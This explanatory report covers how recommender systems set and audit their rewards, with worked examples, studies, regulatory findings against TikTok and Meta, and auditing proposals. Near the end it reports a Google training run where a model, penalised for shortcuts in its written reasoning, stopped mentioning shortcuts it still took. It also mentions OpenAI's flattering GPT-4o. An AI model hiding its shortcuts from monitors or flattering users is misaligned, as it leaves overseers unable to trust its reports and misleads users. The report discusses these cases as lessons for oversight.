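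To estimate D, the team used records of everyone who had discovered each podcast, including people who had searched for it. This assumes that, among people with similar tastes, those who start listening behave the same way afterwards however they found the podcast. People who searched might be more committed, but in a live test the predictions matched listeners' later behaviour almost perfectly.

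In that test, users each got one recommendation and were followed for 60 days. For the 63% of users whose recommendation could depend on which policy they got, the new score increased listening to the recommended podcast by 81% and the number of days they listened to it by 32%. But the new score produced fewer first listens than the old policy, so a team that judged it by first listens would have rejected it.

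The score ignores how a recommendation affects listening to other podcasts. Since people have limited time, a new podcast could replace an old one. A second, nine-week test, which changed a whole row of recommendations, suggests that at least some of the new listening was additional. Total podcast listening in the eighth week was 1.7% higher, and 5.4% more users found a podcast that they kept listening to. The gains built up over many weeks, so an early measurement would have understated them. Both tests measured listening, which may be a fair sign of satisfaction with podcasts but is still a measure of engagement.

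The team focused on the recommended podcast because one recommendation has very little effect on someone's total listening. They compared detecting that effect to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. In their calculations, the narrower focus cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000.

A program can start learning before the 60 days are up. *Impatient Bandits* describes updating the forecast for each item as more of the delayed outcome arrives. In an A/B test, this did better than using only a short-term proxy or waiting for the full result. The benefit depends on how informative the early signs are. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) reports that its method learned faster than an ordinary one when the proxies were helpful, and about as fast when they were useless.

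### How much weight each response deserves

Most proxy rewards add several responses together, as a feed's value model does, and staff usually set the weights by judgment and repeated A/B tests. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out what the weights should depend on. In their model, the best weights for users are proportional to

$$w_j \propto \frac{F_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

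F is a response's "value-faithfulness", or how much more likely people are to respond that way to a better item than to a worse one. The variance σ² measures the random error in the program's predictions of that response, and this error is often larger for rare responses.

Suppose F is 0.2 for likes and 0.1 for clicks, but predictions of likes have four times the variance. A like should then get half the weight of a click, even though it is a better indicator of value. If the company collected enough data to predict both equally well, a like should get twice the weight.

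Creators may also try to manipulate the responses. In the model, two creators compete for one user's attention and make the same effort to attract responses, so their efforts cancel out and the user still sees the better item just as often. The best weights for users therefore do not depend on how easy a response is to manipulate. But creators waste that effort, so the best weights for creators favour responses that are hard to manipulate. The result for users relies on the assumption that tricks leave an item's value unchanged. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, clickbait makes an item worse for the user, which would give a designer another reason to reduce the weight on clicks.

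The researchers tried their formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They used each month's data in 2017 to set weights for six reactions, from "like" to "angry", and ranked the next month's most-viewed links. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed one unit of value and that other reactions showed value to the extent that they correlated with "love". By this definition, their weights produced more value than Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored prediction error. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites.

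The gain in value relies on "love" reactions as a measure of value, but people can love a false story. The other two results are more convincing because they rest on fact-checks and expert ratings of websites, which were not used to set the weights. However, nobody saw these rankings in a real feed, so the test could not show how users or creators would respond.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

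Before a live test, designers can use old logs to estimate how well a new policy would do. They cannot just average the recorded rewards, because the old policy chose what people saw. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

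Each π is the probability that a policy chooses the logged action a in situation x, r is the recorded reward, and n is the number of records.

Of the two invented headlines from the start, A leaves 3.6% of visitors glad they clicked and B leaves 6%. The old policy mostly showed A, and a designer wants to know what would happen if the site mostly showed B.

| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
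| Chance under the old policy | 90% | 10% |
| Chance under the new policy | 20% | 80% |
| Visits in the log | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Glad readers in the log | 324 | 60 |
| Weight on each reader | 0.22 | 8 |
| Glad readers after weighting | 72 | 480 |

The new policy would produce an estimated 552 glad readers per 10,000 visits, or 5.5%, compared with 3.8% under the old policy. The designer makes this estimate without showing the new policy to anyone.

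The method fails if the old policy never showed B, because the log has no data on B. It is also unreliable if B was very rare. Suppose the old policy had shown B to only one visitor in 1,000. The log would contain ten such visits, each with a weight of 800, and each glad reader among them would add 8 percentage points to the estimate. More than half the time, none of the ten would be glad, and the estimate would be only 0.7%. Designers can cap the weights to prevent such jumps, but this introduces a bias. With a cap of 10, the estimate would average about 0.8%, far below the true 5.5%.

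The effective sample size is a useful warning sign. It estimates how many records from the new policy would be as informative as the weighted log:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here w is the weight on each record. The 10,000 visits have an effective sample size of about 1,550 if the old policy showed B 10% of the time, but about 16 if it showed B 0.1% of the time.

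The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, because the weight for a sequence is the product of the weights for its steps. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged actions, the sequence gets a weight of more than 3,000. Even a perfect estimate covers only the logged reward. If the site had recorded clicks but not whether readers were glad, the method would correctly predict that showing B more often would lose clicks, but it could not estimate whether more readers would be glad.

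### ShareChat's randomised weights

ShareChat, an Indian social media company, uses this kind of estimate to choose the weights. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) treat a whole set of weights as one action. They randomly varied the weights on nine predicted responses for 4.5 million users of a short-video app and recorded three weeks of behaviour. They looked for the weights that would have brought the most reward.

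No two random sets of weights are identical, so the log never contains the exact set a designer wants to evaluate. The team therefore used results from similar sets, giving the closest ones the most influence. Including more distant sets makes the estimate steadier but less accurate for the set in question. To avoid choosing weights that had scored well by chance, they maximised a cautious lower limit on the reward instead of the estimate. They also widened the margin of error when the effective sample size was small. In simulations, this made the margins reliable with up to 60 times less data.

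One recommendation is to draw random weights from a bell curve centered on the current weights instead of uniformly from a fixed range. With a fixed range, there are no data outside it, and one common version of the estimate can then rise as the weights move further from the data. A program searching for the highest estimate would then choose weights that the data don't support.

Retention was too noisy to use as the reward because its margin of error included an impossible gain of 300%. The team replaced it with a combination of measures that had given the clearest results in past experiments. They compared the learned weights with the existing ones in two-week tests on two apps, with 6.4 million and 10 million users. The new reward rose in both. Retention, meaning that users came back the next day, showed no clear change on the first app (between −0.05% and +0.07%) and a small gain on the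 second (between +0.01% and +0.25%). The researchers call this an important improvement to people's experience, but they measured only use of the apps.

### Learning a reward instead of writing one

Designers can also train a program to work out the reward. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, have a judge compare two stretches of app use and say which is better. They then train a reward model, as chatbot developers do with comparisons between replies. If the model's rewards add up to R₁ over the first stretch and R₂ over the second, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is

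$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the rewards in two stretches of recommendations total 3 and 2, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first stretch is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until such predictions fit the judge's choices. This produces a reward for every recommendation, although the judge compared only whole stretches.

Although the paper's subtitle mentions "human preferences", a short program made the comparisons in its experiments. Given 20,000 pairs of histories from a video app, the program preferred the history in each pair in which sessions had become longer or visits more frequent. In estimates from logs, the trained recommender scored 21% higher than the best alternative on session length and 55% higher on visit frequency. These results show that the method can learn a rule from comparisons, but not that it captures what people want, because the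 rule was to prefer more engagement. A company could use the same method with people's own judgments, for instance by asking them which of two past weeks on the app they would rather repeat.

*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) uses no judge and aims to allow for people who use the same response differently, such as a reader who comments on articles they love and another who comments only to complain. Its program guesses from a person's response which item they saw. Suppose it showed one of ten articles at random, each with a 10% chance. If the reader scrolls past, as they usually do, its guess barely improves. If the reader comments and the program can now give one article a 35% chance, the comment must depend on what the reader saw. The program counts a response as a strong reaction when the chance more than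 doubles.

Strong reactions can also be negative. The first version of the method treated every strong reaction as satisfaction, and on a real image recommendation service it increased dislikes by 34% compared with a reward handwritten by engineers. The second version also used the fact that certain responses, such as a dislike, are always negative. It performed about as well as the handwritten reward, though the margin of error for dislikes ranged from a 25% fall to a 27% rise. The method therefore still needs people to specify what some responses mean. It also assumes that strong reactions are rare and that each person expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content.

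### Why a two-week winner can lose over a year

The largest platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most of them short. Experts at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues thought that effects seldom change direction after a test ends. Microsoft once looked for an experiment whose significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. The workshop participants also suspected that published reports exaggerate how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

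But they named a few kinds of change where reversals are more likely, including changes to how a platform measures content quality or relevance. Designers often make that kind of change when they alter a reward. The clickbait holdback at Facebook is one example. In another, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People made more searches to complete the same task, so a reward that counted searches would have gone up at first, even though the results were worse. People then gradually came back less often.

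A short test can miss such losses. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. Suppose a new reward promotes clickbait, which immediately adds 0.5% to use but eventually subtracts 1% as people lose trust. If half of the remaining loss appears every 30 days, use is up by 0.22% when a two-week test ends, back to its original level after a month, and down by 0.5% after a year.

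An effect can also grow or shrink over time without changing direction. The gain in daily users from Pinterest's badges shrank from 7% to 2.5%, while some effects of adverts at Pandora more than doubled between two months and a year. Such changes can alter a decision if the benefit has to outweigh a drawback. Even a long test may miss how creators respond to a new reward.

The workshop's participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Companies cannot run one for every change, but they could reserve long experiments for changes to the reward, where reversals are more likely, and rely on short tests for most other changes.

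### Tests that expose a bad reward early

Designers can find some faults before any long experiment by simulating users who differ from one another. Maghakian and colleagues built a simulation from posts by five American news outlets, with a different type of reader for each. A reward based on comments reduced low-quality recommendations for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and The New York Times. The researchers inferred satisfaction from reactions to the posts, so the simulation shows how a reward could fail certain groups but doesn't establish how those readers felt. A simulation also reveals only the problems its designers think to include, as with the burden of messages in Oralytics.

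Designers can also search for the cases that earn the highest reward and review them. Suppose that, in a library of 100,000 videos, 100 have very long watch times because people fall asleep with them playing. A reviewer who watches 50 videos chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing none of these. If the reviewer sorts the videos by watch time first, all of the top 50 could be of this kind. Similarly, generating many replies from Meta's chatbot and reading those predicted to be most likely to get a heart might have revealed the needless goodbyes before users saw them.

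Designers can also test a reward by keeping it fixed and improving the program that maximises it. Pan and colleagues report that models with better results on recorded data often bring no gain, or even a loss, in live tests at Netflix. They say this usually happens when the proxy reward doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction, because a better model then produces more of what the proxy wrongly rewards. They respond by revising the reward instead of discarding the model. A designer can check for this mismatch by training a weaker and a stronger program on the same reward. If the stronger one scores higher on the reward but lower on satisfaction, the reward needs to be revised.

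That comparison requires at least one outcome outside the reward. Milli and colleagues used misinformation and website quality, and a video app could ask a random sample of users whether they regret the time they spent. Goodhart's law applies to this check too if staff keep adjusting the weights until the regret figure looks good. Staff should decide before the test how large a rise in regret would stop the launch. Otherwise, good usage figures may outweigh the warning, as they did with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o.

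## How a reward is audited once the system is running

Companies such as Netflix and Spotify can test a reward on their own users. Regulators and outside researchers have less access. They can read documents the company has written, examine code and weights it has published, or record and rearrange feeds with a browser extension. The best evidence usually comes from the company's own long experiments, which outsiders seldom see.

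### What a Reward Report contains

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard document for programs that keep learning or that their owners regularly retrain. They had already outlined the idea in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022). A Reward Report describes what a program maximises and why, while other documentation, such as model cards, describes the abilities and limits of a finished program. The people who run the program add to the report as they change the program or learn more about its effects.

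The report has six sections. The last column of the table shows what the invented news site with two headlines might write in each.

| Section | What it covers | Possible entry for the news site |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward was in use | Homepage team, since 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | What the reward includes, what staff only monitor, and known ways it can fail | Reward: 1 if a reader clicks and is glad. Monitored: cancelled subscriptions. Known failure: misleading headlines won under the old click reward |
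| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can object | Readers, and reporters whose stories lose the slot. Complaints go to the readers' editor |
| Implementation | How staff measure and combine the parts of the reward | One reader in 50 gets a survey question, and a model predicts the other answers |
| Evaluation | How staff tested the system, and how far the results apply | Two-week test, then a six-month holdback |
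| System maintenance | When staff will review the report, and what they have changed | Every three months, or at once if cancellations rise by 5% |

The second section separates performance metrics, which staff put into the reward or use to tune it, from oversight metrics, which they only watch. Staff have to explain why they keep each oversight metric out of the reward. The last section includes a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other documentation. X's users can already work out from successive code releases that the penalty for "not interested" has risen, and a changelog would also give the reason.

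Working with the chatbot's designers, the researchers wrote an example report on BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with its users' feedback. They asked whether Meta judged performance by conversation length, how often it would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its release. Nobody could answer the last two questions from a list of weights. The question of who had a veto also mattered at OpenAI, which released the flattering version of GPT-4o because it put usage figures ahead of its testers' doubts.

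A company writes its own Reward Report, so readers learn what the company intended and what it chose to measure. They cannot tell whether the report is accurate, and it will leave out any harm that nobody at the company thought of. The company can still use the report to commit to something that others can check. If it commits to a review when cancellations rise by 5%, a regulator can ask for the cancellation figures and find out whether the review took place.

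### Weights without the data

Published code shows how much weight the formula gives each kind of response. In X's code, for example, a copied link counts far more than a like. But the weights alone don't show which posts people see or how much replies matter in practice, because both also depend on the predicted chance of each response. Li and Gao had to build a simulation from real posts to find that X's new weights barely changed their order.

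The effect of a weight also depends on the people who respond. The same five points for a reply may promote helpful answers among gardeners and insults among people arguing about an election.

An auditor cannot tell a company's purpose from the weights in its reward function. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, list fifteen objectives that could pull a platform's recommendations away from independent advice, and describe an "inferential gap" between a system's design and the objective behind it. A company could put a heavy weight on watch time to make more space for adverts, to keep people coming back or to learn their tastes. To find out which, an auditor would have to look at internal documents or at how staff decided which changes to launch.

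Code is most useful for checking a specific promise, such as one to stop using viewing time. Even then, an auditor has to check both whether viewing time has its own weight in the reward and whether the program uses it to predict other responses. If a company set the weight to zero but still used viewing time to predict likes, a person who lingered on sad videos could keep getting more of them. The auditor would also need to confirm that the published code is the code in use, which is difficult when a company stores the working weights elsewhere, as X did in 2025.

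### Recording and rearranging feeds

Even without the company's permission, researchers can use a browser extension to record what particular people saw. Milli's team and Epstein's team used extensions to compare X's ranked feed with other posts from accounts that people followed. An extension can also reorder posts, as in the experiments by Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues, so researchers can measure how a different ranking affects people.

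Auditors can't use the recordings to separate the effect of the engagement reward from that of the rest of the system. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and small groups of users are hard to study. Milli's audit had 806 participants, so if 2% of users are vulnerable to some kind of content and volunteer as often as everyone else, it would include about 16 of them.

Extensions work mainly on computers, so they are of little use for auditing phone apps. An auditor can instead create test accounts and give each one a fixed pattern of behaviour. For instance, two accounts could open the same videos, but one watches every video about loneliness to the end while the other leaves those videos after two seconds. If the feeds then diverge, viewing time must have had some influence. This test shows clearly how the system reacts, but it provides no evidence about harm, because a test account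 has no user whose mood or sleep could suffer.

### Holdbacks and the people in them

A company can use a holdback, a group of users who don't get a change to the reward, to measure what the change caused over many months, including its effects on wellbeing if the company asked users about it. But the company decides which outcomes to measure and whether to publish the results. Holdbacks are also a serious problem when the change is meant to protect people, because some users have to go without it.

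In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it from flooding users with harmful content. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on a sealed company document, reports that TikTok kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. The test ran for up to a year and measured whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness". The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos the teenager had seen in their last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke no rules, and almost 10% broke the rules.

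One case can't establish that the old feed caused the death, but it does show the risk a holdback can pose to someone in it. Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* that when Bloomberg asked about the document, TikTok said it invests heavily in safety, including systems and teams that remove harmful videos.

TikTok's group was also much larger than it needed to be to test for a change in time spent. By the sample-size formula given earlier for surveys, about 157,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations (SD), and TikTok's group was nearly 100 times that size. Detecting rare harms takes more people, but the reported purpose was to measure engagement.

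*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) describes a second kind of test. In a lawsuit against TikTok, the state claims that in 2023 thousands of people who tried to reset their recommendations received a version of the tool that did nothing. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who got the working version to see how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue. A product manager reportedly objected that a placebo conflicted with the tool's purpose of giving users control.

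TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) also reports that the company confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep "the original experience" during tests. It denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

A placebo has a scientific advantage because it lets researchers compare people who all asked for a reset, and those people differ from people who don't ask. TikTok could instead have chosen at random who saw the button, so that nobody would believe they had a protection they lacked, but that would have taken many more people. Suppose 2% of those who see the button use it, and the reset changes their time on the app by 0.1 SD. A test among people who press the button needs about 1,600 people in each group.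 Comparing everyone who could see the button with everyone who couldn't requires detecting an average change of 0.002 SD, which takes about 3.9 million people in each group. TikTok has enough users to do this.

A holdback is easiest to defend when staff don't know whether a change will help. If they have good reason to think it protects people, they can introduce it to everyone in random order over a few weeks and compare early groups with late ones, but they lose information about long-run effects. Facebook, for example, needed far longer than a few weeks to discover that its terms against clickbait increased activity. If a company does use a holdback for a change that protects people from self-harm content, it could keep the holdback small, leave out minors and decide beforehand what would end it.

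### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders several of these kinds of access. The obligations that bear most directly on a reward are these:

| Article | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in its terms and conditions the main criteria by which it recommends items, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them |
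| 34 | Assess at least once a year how its service, including its recommender, could create systemic risks, such as serious harm to mental wellbeing |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explanations of how its algorithms work and how it tests them, and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks |

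Article 27 covers most online platforms, while the other articles apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These now include ChatGPT, which the European Commission has designated a very large search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

A company can comply with Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act without publishing any numbers. "We consider what you watch and like" may be a true account of the main criteria, but nobody could use it to calculate a score. Article 40 goes much further by letting a regulator ask about tests, including holdbacks. Getting the data can be slow. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not met its duties to give researchers access even to public data.

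### The findings against Meta and TikTok

On 10 July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram breach the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission says that Meta disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and that its time-limit tools are too easy to dismiss. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

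Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic. In practice, "less engagement-oriented" also doesn't specify a reward. Meta could meet that description by reducing the weight on comments, adding a survey term, or doing both by a trivial amount.

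The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026) says the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and reached the preliminary finding that TikTok had neither assessed nor reduced the risk adequately. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

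Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that EU officials used TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

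TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said its users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), this is the fifth case in which the Commission has made preliminary findings against the company, and none has yet had far-reaching consequences.

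TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how a company can fulfil its duty to report without measuring the relevant effect. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok relies on "dispersion" models, which are meant to prevent runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. The assessment doesn't disclose how much repetition the models allow. In it, TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before such measures and medium after them, partly because it removes many rule-breaking videos about suicide and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether dispersion works.

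Even the share of sad videos in a feed would be a poor measure of how often sad videos come one after another. In both of the invented feeds below, 20% of the videos are sad. In the first, each video is chosen independently, so a sad video is followed by another sad one 20% of the time. In the second, this happens 80% of the time.

| | Independent feed | Repetitive feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sad videos | 20% | 20% |
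| Average length of an unbroken series of sad videos | 1.25 | 5 |
| Series that reach at least five videos | 0.16% | 41% |

An auditor who received only totals could not tell the two feeds apart. To check whether dispersion works, the auditor needs the order in which individual people saw their videos, both with and without dispersion.

### Laws on feeds and companion chatbots

Other laws avoid the problem of measuring effects by regulating the data a feed uses. New York's 2024 SAFE for Kids Act requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed", defined mainly as one that uses information about the user or the user's device to recommend content. A regulator can check that from code and data flows without proving harm. The definition also covers a feed that uses personal information to recommend what a teenager would later be glad to have seen, so the law restricts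 good rewards as well as bad ones.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, according to Martin. A formula that gave 99.9% of its weight to engagement and 0.1% to a survey prediction could satisfy a literal reading of "solely" while producing almost the same feed as engagement alone. In the United States, a Senate committee advanced the Kids Online Safety Act in August 2026, but Reddick reports that it is unlikely to pass in the current session. TikTok has agreed to change how its app works for teenagers in Alabama as part of a settlement of up to $300 million.

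California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, regulates what a chatbot does in conversation. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone can test for these reminders with an ordinary account. The law does not stop a company from using conversation length as a reward in training, so a chatbot that reminds teenagers to take breaks could also have learned to make leaving difficult.

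### A measure kept out of the reward

A number that is part of the reward is weak evidence about the system, because the program has learned to raise that number by any available means. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets staff look for signs of cheating. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

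Staff who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked very well. They could discover the problem only by checking what the model had done. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same could happen with a rule against repetition. Suppose a feed's reward includes a penalty for showing five videos in a row that a classifier labels sad. The program could avoid the penalty by inserting a cat video after every four sad ones, which would leave the feed 80% sad. It could also favour sad videos that the classifier fails to recognise. Either way, the penalty would fall to zero. An auditor who had psychologists judge a random sample of whole sessions would see that little had improved.

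This is why the oversight metrics in a Reward Report have to stay out of the reward. Even then, staff can learn what the auditor measures and adjust the feed to suit, so the Commission keeps its testing methods secret. But this means independent researchers can't check whether the tests were sound. As a compromise, the Commission could publish each audit's methods once it is finished and use different videos and questions in the next.

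### What a full audit would ask for

An auditor with the powers of a regulator could ask a company for:

- The reward formula and every change to it, with the date and the reason.
- What the program predicted and what people then did, broken down by group. If it underestimates how often teenagers report a kind of post, even a large penalty on reports won't keep that post out of their feeds.
- The probability with which the system chose each item it showed. Where the choices were partly random, an auditor could use inverse propensity weighting to estimate the results of a different policy without a new experiment on anyone.
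- The order in which a random sample of people saw items, so that the auditor can measure repetition.
- The results of all long holdbacks, including unfavourable ones, for the most exposed users as well as on average.
- The records of launch decisions, including any warnings that managers overruled.
- Answers from randomly chosen users to questions that the auditor writes and that the company may not use for training.

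These records would reveal what individuals watched when they were unhappy, so the auditor should analyse them on the company's own computers and take away only totals. A regulator could obtain much of the list under Article 40, but few university teams could handle it all. A team that could get only one item should probably choose the holdback results, because they come closest to showing how the reward affected people. It should also ask which outcomes the company could have measured but left out.
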